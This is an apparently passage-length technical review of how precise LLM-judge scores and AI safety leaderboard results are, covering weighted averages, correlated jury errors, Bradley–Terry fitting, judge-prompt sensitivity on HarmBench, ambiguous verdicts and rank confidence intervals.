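Girrbach and colleagues report gains of up to 5 percentage points, though the rounded averages for Phi-4 differ by 6. If the whole-number scores came from single runs at temperature 0.7, as in the team's earlier experiment, some of the improvement may come from removing random variation rather than from the decimals. The gains also vary by dataset. For Llama, the weighted average was 13 points more accurate on RewardBench-2 but only 2 points more accurate on human preferences from MT-bench.

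Weighted averages failed for two judges. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to grade text, didn't follow the instruction to reply with only a number, so the software found no usable probabilities where it expected the score. Qwen3 14B did worse with weighted averages than with whole numbers. When it ranked 22 responses to the same prompt, its weighted averages had a rank correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its whole numbers. Anyone using the method therefore has to check it on each new judge, because the number of decimals in a score doesn't show whether the method worked.

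Probabilities of "yes" mostly fall near 0 or 1. Two good responses might get 0.991 and 0.997. Their order may be informative, but the numbers aren't percentages of quality. Rescaling can spread the probabilities out without changing their order. The "yes" probabilities of Phi-4, Llama and Selene had average correlations of 0.52 or 0.53 with known ratings, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for whole-number scores.

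Weighted averages correlated with known ratings about as well as whole numbers did (0.59 and 0.59 for Phi-4, 0.60 and 0.61 for Llama, 0.64 and 0.63 for Selene). This fits the earlier calculation, in which rounding to whole numbers added little to a judge's error. Decimals help when two texts would otherwise tie, but they don't make the scores much more accurate overall.

The probe worked even for the two judges whose weighted averages failed. It can be trained without human labels. Girrbach and colleagues got similar results by using stronger models' answers as good examples and weaker models' answers as bad ones. A probe trained this way might learn to recognise a stronger model's style as well as better answers. Its accuracy also varied between datasets. With Phi-4, it was right on 88% of the pairs in JudgeBench, compared with 59% for whole-number scores, but on only about 67% of the pairs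 in UltraFeedback, where whole-number scores were right on 76%. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

### Judges that reason, and services that hide probabilities

A written explanation reduced the gain from the weighted average for every judge in the RewardBench table, with the mean gain falling from 7.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a narrower distribution of scores. On the 1–9 scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one.

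The four judges date from 2024 and wrote only brief explanations. Current reasoning models write much more before they answer, which could narrow the distribution further, but these experiments don't test that. Gemini's scores for the database query do show that some information can remain after a written analysis.

Many services don't provide the probabilities. Kwok and colleagues name GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples and propose a workaround. GPT-5.5 writes an analysis of two attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the analysis and the attempts and scores the attempts, and the software uses Gemini's probabilities. The table compares this method with the whole-number scores that GPT-5.5 gives directly. The third column is a new calculation that adds half the number of tied pairs to the number of correctly ordered pairs.

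| Runs averaged | GPT-5.5: right / tied | GPT-5.5 with coin tosses | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 / 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6 / 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1 / 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The workaround appears to gain 5.2 points with one run, but breaking ties at random gains slightly more without a second model. The decimals removed all the ties but didn't improve the choices. The test doesn't rule out that GPT-5.5's own probabilities would do better, since the software never received them.

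Another workaround is to average many sampled scores, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the mean of 20 samples has a standard error of 0.18. Reducing this to 0.1 would take 64 samples.

### How much information one printed digit can hold

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured how much variety is lost when a model prints a single digit. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rated their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations. The models rated their own states rather than the quality of a text, so the results apply to judges only by analogy.

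The researchers calculated the entropy of the digits, which measures in bits how varied and unpredictable they are:

entropy = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of answers with the digit s. A digit can't carry more information about anything than its entropy, which would be log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if a model used all ten digits equally often. The entropy of the most probable digit averaged only 0.53 to 1.06 bits, depending on the state. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy shows that the ten-value scale had only as much variety as 1.4 to 2.1 equally common values.

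The probability-weighted ratings, sorted into ten equal bins, had an entropy of 0.85 to 1.54 bits, equivalent to 1.8 to 2.9 equally common values. For three of the four states, they also agreed better than the most probable digit did with a probe of the model's internal activations. For happiness, the correlation with the probe was 0.44 for the weighted ratings and 0.35 for the most probable digit.

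But that probe read the activations as the model began its answer, after the question had changed them. Where ratings had a significant positive link with the probe, the probe explained 13.6% of their variance when read after the question and 2.0% when read before it. The decimals reflected something real inside the model, but mostly not the state that the question asked about. A judge's decimals could similarly reflect the prompt's effect on it more than the quality of the text.

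### Repeated runs and juries

Averaging several runs also breaks some ties. In the GPT-5.5 test above, averaging 16 runs instead of using one reduced ties from 10.9% to 5.0%. With coin tosses for the remaining ties, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.6%, a small gain for 16 times as many runs.

Asking different questions may be a better use of extra runs than repeating the same one. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini score each Terminal-Bench attempt on whether it met the task's requirements, whether its output matched the expected result, and whether its logs showed signs of failure. Each score alone was right on 75.2–76.4% of pairs, and their average was right on 78.3%. Averaging 16 runs of the scoring method raised accuracy by a similar amount, from 74.7% to 77.5%.

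A jury combines the verdicts or scores of several judges, or several runs of one judge. More votes help most when the voters make different mistakes. If n votes have errors of the same size and an average correlation of ρ between them, the jury is worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten votes count as ten if the voters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but as only one if all ten voters make the same mistakes (ρ = 1). As the number of votes n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

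Yang and colleagues measured this correlation at temperature 0.7 for juries made of repeated runs of one judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it for juries of different models. The table's figures for five runs of the Qwen3 and MiniMax judges are new calculations from the reported correlations.

| Jury | Error correlation | Votes | Effective votes | Ceiling |
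|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Repeated runs of one MiniMax judge | 0.66–0.71 | 5 | 1.3–1.4 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Repeated runs of one Qwen3 judge | 0.94–0.97 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.1 |

Taking five votes from a Qwen3 judge instead of one barely improves its accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs, the smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge is unusual because it did worse than chance. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, since a majority of voters who are usually wrong is wrong even more often. Yang's LLMBar juries provide better evidence that errors are correlated.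 The formula for independent votes was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points in predicting their accuracy, while a version that included the correlation was off by 0.8.

Judges from different companies still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding weaker judges that made different errors increased the number of independent votes the jury was worth, but not its accuracy. A jury of six strong and five small models was worth 3.8 independent votes and was right 91.5% of the time.

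Kohli used tasks with 100 human labels per item, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, a majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 items in the main dataset, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. These models are older than those in the strongest trio of Hossain and colleagues, but the newer models shared even more of their errors.

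Correlated errors also make a mean look too precise. If ten judges each have a standard error of 0.6 points, the standard error of their mean is 0.19 points when their errors are independent, but 0.32 when they amount to only 3.5 effective votes. The second figure assumes that errors in scores are as strongly correlated as errors in verdicts. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which ten judges compare 100 pairs of responses, giving 1,000 votes. The difference between the two sets of responses is significant in a test that treats the votes as independent, but not in one that treats each pair as one observation. This discrepancy occurred in up to 28% of their comparisons.

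### Scores fitted to pairwise verdicts

Many pairwise verdicts can also produce fine scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and calculates the chance that text A beats text B from the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B)))

Software estimates the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the estimated difference is ln(60/40) = 0.41. This estimate can be calculated to any number of decimals, but its standard error is about 0.20, so the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81. For two nearly equal texts, the standard error is about 2/√n, where n is the number of independent verdicts between them. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from 50% would take about 2,400 verdicts.

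Repeating a comparison ten times with one judge doesn't give ten independent verdicts. If a deterministic judge always picks text A over text B, the best-fitting difference in strength is infinite, even if A is only slightly better. Comparisons with other texts help to place A and B on a common scale. When models are being compared instead of texts, comparisons on many different questions give more independent evidence. The scale has no fixed zero, because adding 5 to every strength changes none of the predictions, so a strength of 1.37 has no meaning outside the set of texts that produced it.

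The fitted strengths also inherit the judge's biases, such as the preference for certain positions that Gondara and colleagues found. Comparing each pair in both orders reduces that problem, and Wang and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how the two results are combined. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of winning in one order and a 40% chance in the other. Counting verdicts gives each side one win, but averaging the probabilities gives A a 65% chance. For Llama-3.1-8B with three permitted answers, averaging the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties earning half a point under both methods, so the probabilities evidently contained information that the verdicts had lost.

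Kwok and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry formula in the other direction, to turn scores into win probabilities. Their scores run from 0 to 1, so even a perfect score against the lowest possible score gives a win probability of only 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. These probabilities can rank attempts, but they don't measure how often the judge is right.

Their tournament also shows that additional comparisons soon add little. With 20 attempts per Terminal-Bench task, an attempt chosen at random succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selecting the winner after 4,723 comparisons across all the tasks raised this to 66.2%, and 13,111 comparisons raised it to 67.4%.

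### Correcting a mean with human scores

None of these methods removes a judge's severity from the mean of its scores. Statisticians can estimate the error from a small sample with human scores and subtract it, a method called prediction-powered inference. It extends the idea of reference items to means, and also calculates the uncertainty that remains:

corrected mean = mean of all judge scores + mean of (human score − judge score) in the sample

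Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and the mean score is 8.2. People then score a random sample of 100 of those answers, and their scores average 0.5 points lower than the judge's on the same answers. Subtracting that difference gives a corrected mean of 7.7.

The correction removes the steady error in the mean relative to the human raters, but adds random error from the small sample. If the human and judge scores both have a standard deviation of 1.5, using the 100 human scores alone gives a standard error of 0.15. Whether the judge's scores improve on that depends on their correlation with the human scores. A refined version of the method gives the judge less weight when the correlation is low. The table is calculated for this example and ignores the small error from the 10,000 judge scores.

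| Correlation with human scores | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, best weight | Human scores saved with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 64% |

When the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, the simple correction is no more precise than ignoring the judge, and at 0.3 it is less precise. With the best weight, the share of human scores saved is the square of the correlation. The judges in Sunkavalli's study had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, so they would save only 22–31% of those scores.

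Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. This limit matters most for the newest models, which may have no stronger model to judge them.

In the example, the corrected mean of 7.7 has a standard error of about 0.1, so even its first decimal is uncertain. Scoring more answers with the judge would barely reduce this error, because nearly all of it comes from the human sample. The correction applies only to the mean, so it does not break ties between individual scores.

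## Safety leaderboards

A safety leaderboard ranks language models by how often they give harmful answers. Its operators send every model the same few hundred requests, such as one for help with a cyberattack, and a judge labels each response as harmful or safe. The share labelled harmful is the model's harmful-response rate, and the model with the lowest rate ranks first. The judge outputs a single word, so any decimals on the leaderboard come from averaging.

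HarmBench, a widely used safety test, has 400 requests. If a judge labels 53 of a model's responses harmful, the rate is 13.25%, and each further harmful verdict adds 0.25 points. The count alone would justify a decimal or two, but every step adds error. The 400 requests are a sample of what a malicious user might ask, and sampling alone gives a rate near 13% a standard error of about 1.7 points. The model may answer the same request differently next time. The verdict depends on the judge model, its prompt and chance, and responses that neither help nor refuse need a separate rule. Ranking then puts two models at least one place apart even if their counts differ by a single response.

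### Twelve prompts for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured how much the judge's prompt affects its judgments. Six models answered each HarmBench request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses with 12 prompts at temperature 0. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Six asked the judge to go through the response claim by claim, and six asked for one overall assessment. Within each group, half the prompts described the judge as a safety expert and half only stated the task. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of these four kinds of prompt.

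The last column of the table gives the largest difference between wordings of the same kind of prompt.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Difference in points | Difference from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
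| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The kind of prompt mattered less than its wording. Asking for an overall assessment instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the average rate of harmful verdicts by about 3 points, and leaving out the expert persona raised it by 1.5. But the judge labelled 17.8% of DeepSeek's responses harmful when instructed to "perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness", and 35.1% when instructed to "decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Few people would expect such a large difference from reading the two instructions. The effect is also larger than in the policy-rewording tests by Weng and colleagues, where the worst rewording changed about a tenth of one judge's verdicts beyond ordinary variation.

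Much of the disagreement concerns copyright requests, for which the rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and the rate for harassment was 0% with every prompt. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, a difference of about 12 points. People disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful, and the prompts included no rule for deciding this.

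The precision of DeepSeek's "13.3%" depends on the question it is used to answer. If the question is how the model would do on similar requests with the same prompt, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 3 before the decimal point is uncertain and the 3 after it is meaningless. If the question is how often the model gives harmful answers, the choice of prompt is also a source of error. DeepSeek's 12 rates have a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Three are in the teens, four in the twenties and five in the thirties, so even the first digit is uncertain. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3% and 5%, and "about 4%" is a fair summary of it. Both models' rates are reported to one decimal place, and a reader who saw results from only one prompt couldn't tell which model's rate varied more with the prompt.

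Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt is right. Either the strictest or the most lenient prompt may be closest to what experts would decide. Averaging over the prompts gives DeepSeek a rate of 26%, but if most of the prompts are too strict, the average will be too strict as well.

The order of the models was much more stable than their rates. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.89, so two prompts typically disagreed on the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek had the highest rate with all 12 prompts. MiniMax had the lowest rate with 11 prompts and tied with GPT-4.1 for the lowest with the other. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet with nine prompts, a lower rate with two, and the same rate with one.

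Zhang also simulated a thousand other sets of requests, each made by drawing 400 at random, with repeats, from the original 400. In 83.6% of these simulations, the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet depended on which of the 12 prompts was used. A single exception among the 12 is enough to count, so any two prompts may still usually give the same order. The order of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax depended on the prompt in 51.5% of the simulations. Only DeepSeek's last place was secure, although Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable.

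In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judges, and mean tau fell to 0.74. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of responses harmful, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax. But GLM-5 had received the third wording of every kind of prompt, and those wordings had also produced the highest rates of harmful labels for most models when Sonnet was the judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether GLM-5's higher rate came from the judge or from its prompts.

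### Responses that are neither harmful nor safe

Some benchmarks let the judge give a middle label. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) examines how that label affects the rankings of 26 small models, which have 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The judge, GPT-4o, scored each response 0 if it was harmful, 1 if it was safe and 0.5 if it was neither, and the leaderboard reported the mean.

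A 0.5 on HarmBench means the model neither complied with the request nor refused it. Small models often get this score because they write gibberish or change the subject. The next table shows four small models, with their mean scores recalculated for three ways of counting these ambiguous responses.

| Model | Harmful / ambiguous / safe | Ambiguous counts as 0 | As 0.5 | As 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
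| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 / 23 / 68% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 / 40 / 59% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 / 86 / 13% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Danube2 1.8B | 51 / 34 / 14% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Llama and Gemma both score 0.79, but Llama refuses more often and Gemma does harm less often. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, looks considerably safer than Danube2 on the usual scale. It rarely did anything harmful, apparently because it rarely did what it was asked. GPT-2 Small and Danube2 score the same if ambiguous responses count as 0.

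Shaik and colleagues tried six ways of handling ambiguous responses, including giving partial credit and leaving them out, and recorded each model's best and worst rank. Among 16 models on HarmBench, the two ranks were on average 7.4 places apart with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with Llama 3.1 405B. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and plainly unsafe requests, only 3–6% of the verdicts were ambiguous, and the two ranks differed by about one place.

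More verdicts can't solve this problem. The study has over 715,000, and the ranks still depend on how much a 0.5 counts. The ambiguous middle label is also systematic rather than random. On HarmBench, software could predict it from features such as a response's length and fluency with a balanced accuracy of 79%, where guessing gives 50%. The label therefore partly measures how well a model writes. The problem is smaller for larger models, which received far fewer ambiguous labels on another of the benchmarks.

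Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the mean by the share of clear verdicts. GPT-2 Small's score would fall from 0.56 to 0.08 and Danube2's from 0.32 to 0.21, putting Danube2 ahead. Someone who cares mainly about harm would object, because Danube2 gave harmful answers to half the requests and GPT-2 Small to 1% of them. The study also recommends printing the three percentages side by side, which lets readers decide how to weight them.

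### Ten reruns of a whole leaderboard

Ayyagari's reruns, described earlier, also produced ten complete leaderboards for each judge. They rank ten models on two general benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts). On both, the judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed older model, and a model's score is its win rate. Neither is a safety benchmark, but the statistics are the same.

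The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the same top model, top three and top five in all ten runs, even though some of its verdicts changed. Further down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, changed places in four of the ten runs.

The other judges were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 put different models in its top three in more than half of pairs of runs. Haiku 4.5 almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs because the fifth and sixth models had nearly the same score.

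Ayyagari then used a bootstrap, which simulates repeating the whole evaluation, to test how many of the nine pairs of neighbours on each leaderboard could be separated. Each simulation draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then picks one of the judge's ten runs for each prompt and recalculates the scores. Two neighbours count as separated if the higher one stays ahead in at least 95% of the 20,000 simulations. With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 pairs on Arena-Hard and 4 of the 9 on AlpacaEval were not separated.

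To find the cause, Ayyagari repeated the simulation with one source of variation at a time. The table gives the number of unresolved pairs on Arena-Hard.

| Judge | Only the prompts vary | Only the judge's runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Noise from the judge is enough to make three or four pairs of models indistinguishable, but nearly all of those pairs would be indistinguishable anyway because the number of prompts is limited. Removing the judge's random error would therefore leave almost as many pairs indistinguishable.

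A rough calculation shows why the choice of prompts matters more than the judge's inconsistency between runs. Two runs of Gemini disagree on 4.9% of Arena-Hard verdicts. If each verdict counts as 1 or 0, its variance between runs is half of that, or 0.025, and the difference between two models has twice that variance, 0.049. Over 500 prompts, the judge adds a standard error of √(0.049/500), or 1.0 percentage points, to the gap between two win rates. The gap also depends on the prompts, because each model does better on some of them. If these real differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the choice of prompts adds a standard error of 0.4/√500, or 1.8 points. Because errors combine through their squares, the total is about 2.0 points, hardly more than the error from the prompts alone.

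Ten reruns reduce the total in this example from 2.0 points to about 1.8. Using the same number of verdicts on ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 0.65, but would require writing the extra prompts and collecting the models' answers. For Ayyagari's ten models, gaps of less than about 3 percentage points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 points on MT-bench are too small to show that one model is better.

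### Adding a second judge

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's large model beating its small one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight of those also held in every run of the judges from a second company.

This criterion is strict because each additional judge adds ten runs in which an ordering can fail. One of the four overturned orderings failed in only one run out of ten. If the majority of each judge's runs decides, 10 of the 15 orderings hold. The expected orderings came mostly from companies' product ranges and public rankings, so a failure doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. It may favour its own answers, but the difference may also come from how judges treat incomplete answers, since about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off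 at a length limit.

Pooling the judges' verdicts as if all judges were equally good can make matters worse. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a factor to the Bradley–Terry model for how sharply each judge distinguishes between models:

P(A beats B according to judge k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ × (strength of A − strength of B)))

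A judge with γ near 0 chooses almost at random, and a judge with a large γ nearly always picks the stronger model. In simulations with unequal judges, the ordinary statistical model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased value.

On conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked third when all judges had equal weight and first under the weighted model, which matched the human vote. But the weighted strengths of GPT-4 and Claude-v1 were 0.728 and 0.725, each with an interval of about ±0.21, so GPT-4's first place depends on a third decimal place that is not meaningful. The method also gives more weight to judges that fit the common ranking better. It assumes that the judges' remaining errors are independent, but the juries discussed earlier shared many of their errors. A bias shared by most judges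 would raise their weights.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard can print the uncertainty of a rank directly. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, describe how to construct such an interval. Software tests every pair of models for a significant difference and then counts for each model:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly better

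worst possible rank = number of models − number that are significantly worse

Zhang's rates for one of the 12 prompts provide an example. The calculation is new and somewhat cautious because it uses only the printed rates. All the models answered the same requests, so tests on the individual responses would be more sensitive.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | Usual rank | 95% interval for the rank |
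|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 1 | 1–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 2 (tie) | 1–5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 2 (tie) | 1–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 4 | 1–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 5 | 2–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 6 | 6 |

Six models make 15 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 30 tests. Holm's correction makes false alarms unlikely among so many tests by setting a stricter limit than the usual 5%. The clearest difference has to pass at 5%/30, the next at 5%/29, and so on until one fails. Six differences pass. DeepSeek is significantly worse than each of the other five models, and GLM-5 is significantly worse than MiniMax. MiniMax therefore has no model significantly above it and two significantly below it, which gives it a rank range of 1 to 4.

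Intervals also avoid a problem with shared ranks. The test separates MiniMax from GLM-5, but it can't separate either of them from Sonnet. If every pair the test can't separate had to share a rank, all three models would share one, even though MiniMax and GLM-5 differ.

These intervals hold for all six models at once, with 95% confidence. Neuhof and Benjamini also describe narrower intervals that are each right 95% of the time when taken alone. Those suit a developer who asks about one model chosen in advance. Someone who picks the winner from the finished table needs the wider intervals, because luck partly determines which model comes first.

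The result also depends on what counts as an independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models that had taken MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, using 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had its own rank, but that ranking is valid only for those exact questions and prompts. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. On a safety leaderboard, the kinds of hazard correspond to the subjects. A model that is safe on the seven kinds in HarmBench may do worse on an eighth, and 400 requests from seven kinds reveal less about that than 400 independent observations would.

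Neuhof and Benjamini let the user set a margin, such as 2 percentage points, to exclude differences too small to matter. One model then counts as better than another only if its lead is significantly larger than the margin. With the 2-point margin, the MMLU intervals overlapped even when every answer was counted separately. None of these intervals accounts for sources of error that are missing from the data. The example above uses only one prompt, and a different prompt reverses the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet.

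### How leaderboards print their results

The precision of leaderboard scores varies widely in 2026. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a general index, reports scores to two decimals. In October 2026 it gave MiMo V2.6 Pro 55.20% and Grok 4.7 54.95%. If the index were a simple share of tasks passed and each model had its own sample of tasks, it would take about 300,000 tasks per model to distinguish that 0.25-point difference from chance. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce that number, but probably not to the size of an ordinary benchmark.

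Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific images, reports scores in whole percentages. The company ran each task three times and describes models at 60% and 59% as scoring similarly. With 161 tasks, the standard error of a score near 60% is about 4 points, so even whole percentages are more precise than necessary.

EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* has a safety index that gives each model a letter grade and a whole-number score out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash (67), Grok 4.1 Fast (66) and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale (65) all get a B, and 65 is the lowest score that earns one. DeepSeek's three component scores are 50, 78 and 67, which average exactly 65. Losing two points on any one of them would lower its grade to a C.

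The industry consortium MLCommons publishes only grades for its AILuminate safety benchmark. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 systems, most of them from 2024, under four of the five possible grades. Four systems are "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Systems with the same grade are listed alphabetically, so the eight "Good" systems are in effect tied. The list gives exact versions for some systems. In a note, MLCommons warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the evaluator models and variation in the systems' responses. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire, in *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), that the aim was a grade a non-expert could understand and reason with.

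A leaderboard also has to list the judge's version, because the shifts described earlier between versions would be large enough to change the rankings in tables like these.

### Grades and their edges

AILuminate grades a system by comparing its rate of violating responses with that of a reference, which MLCommons constructs from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if its rate is below 0.5 times the reference's, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times, "Fair" above 1.5 times and "Poor" above 3 times. "Excellent" is an absolute standard of less than 0.1% violating responses.

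A relative scale should cancel part of the judge's severity, because a strict judge also finds more violations in the reference's responses. As a rough test, the next table applies the AILuminate limits to Zhang's rates from all 12 prompts, with GLM-5 standing in for the reference. The calculation is new and uses rounded rates. Three of the ratios are within 0.01 of a limit, so rounding could have put them on the wrong side of it.

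| Model | Rate | Rate divided by GLM-5's | Grades over 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3–37.5% | 1.3–1.9 | 10 Fair, 2 Good |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8–21.9% | 0.6–1.1 | 12 Good |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9–17.7% | 0.5–0.8 | 10 Good, 2 Very Good |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2–5.2% | 0.2–0.5 | 12 Very Good |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0–4.2% | 0.0–0.3 | 11 Very Good, 1 Excellent |

DeepSeek's highest rate is 2.8 times its lowest, but the highest ratio of its rate to GLM-5's is only 1.5 times the lowest. Of the 60 grades, 55 match their model's most common grade. A reader who saw results from only one prompt would be much less likely to get a misleading grade than a misleading percentage.

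Critics object that grades can make two nearly identical systems look very different. With one prompt, DeepSeek's ratio is almost exactly 1.5, so a single verdict could decide between "Good" and "Fair". This happens less often when grades are wider. If systems are spread evenly along a scale and every measurement has the same standard error, 37% of systems would get a different grade on a second measurement when each grade is three standard errors wide (the spacing of distinguishable levels), and 19% would when each is six wide. Nearly all of them would move by one grade.

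The objection that grades can separate nearly equal systems is correct, but it also applies to decimal scores. A ranked table has a boundary between every pair of neighbours, so it separates even the two models 0.25 points apart on the Vals AI index. Grades have fewer boundaries, though each is more conspicuous. A buyer who will accept only systems above some level of safety also has to draw a line somewhere, and more decimal places don't make a system near that line easier to classify. It would help to mark borderline cases, for example as "Good, possibly Fair", and to collect more data on those systems before anyone relies on the grade.

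Wide grades also hide progress. A system could cut its violation rate by more than half, from 1.4 to 0.6 times the reference's, and still be graded "Good". Because MLCommons chooses the reference from models available at the time, an unchanged system's grade can fall when better small models appear. A developer who wants to track one system needs the underlying rate as well as the grade.

### Reporting rules and what they cost

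Ayyagari proposes that leaderboard operators run the judge at least five times, use at least two judges from different companies, publish the results of every run, and treat two models as tied when a bootstrap on their shared prompts can't distinguish their scores. Operators should also make sure the provider computes each verdict afresh instead of returning a stored answer. Zhang recommends that they also publish the exact judge prompt, and says they could report the range of results over several wordings. Shaik and colleagues want them to report the share of ambiguous verdicts next to the mean score.

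Judging is fairly cheap. Ayyagari's main experiment cost about $5,000 for roughly half a million verdicts, or about one cent each. At that price, five runs by each of two judges on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts would cost about $50 per model. Judging 400 HarmBench responses with 12 different prompts would cost about the same. That is negligible next to the cost of training a large model, but a small team that evaluates dozens of variants a day would pay five times as much for five runs as for one.

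For DeepSeek's harmful-response rate, the wording of the judge's prompt contributes a standard deviation of nearly 9 points, while the choice of 400 requests contributes about 2. Reruns with the same prompt don't measure the effect of wording, so a safety team that can afford 12 sets of verdicts would learn more from 12 wordings than from 12 runs of one wording. A few reruns are still necessary to find out whether the judge often changes its verdict on the same response. Five is the bare minimum, because even if all five verdicts on a response agree, the judge might still decide the other way up to about 45% of the time.

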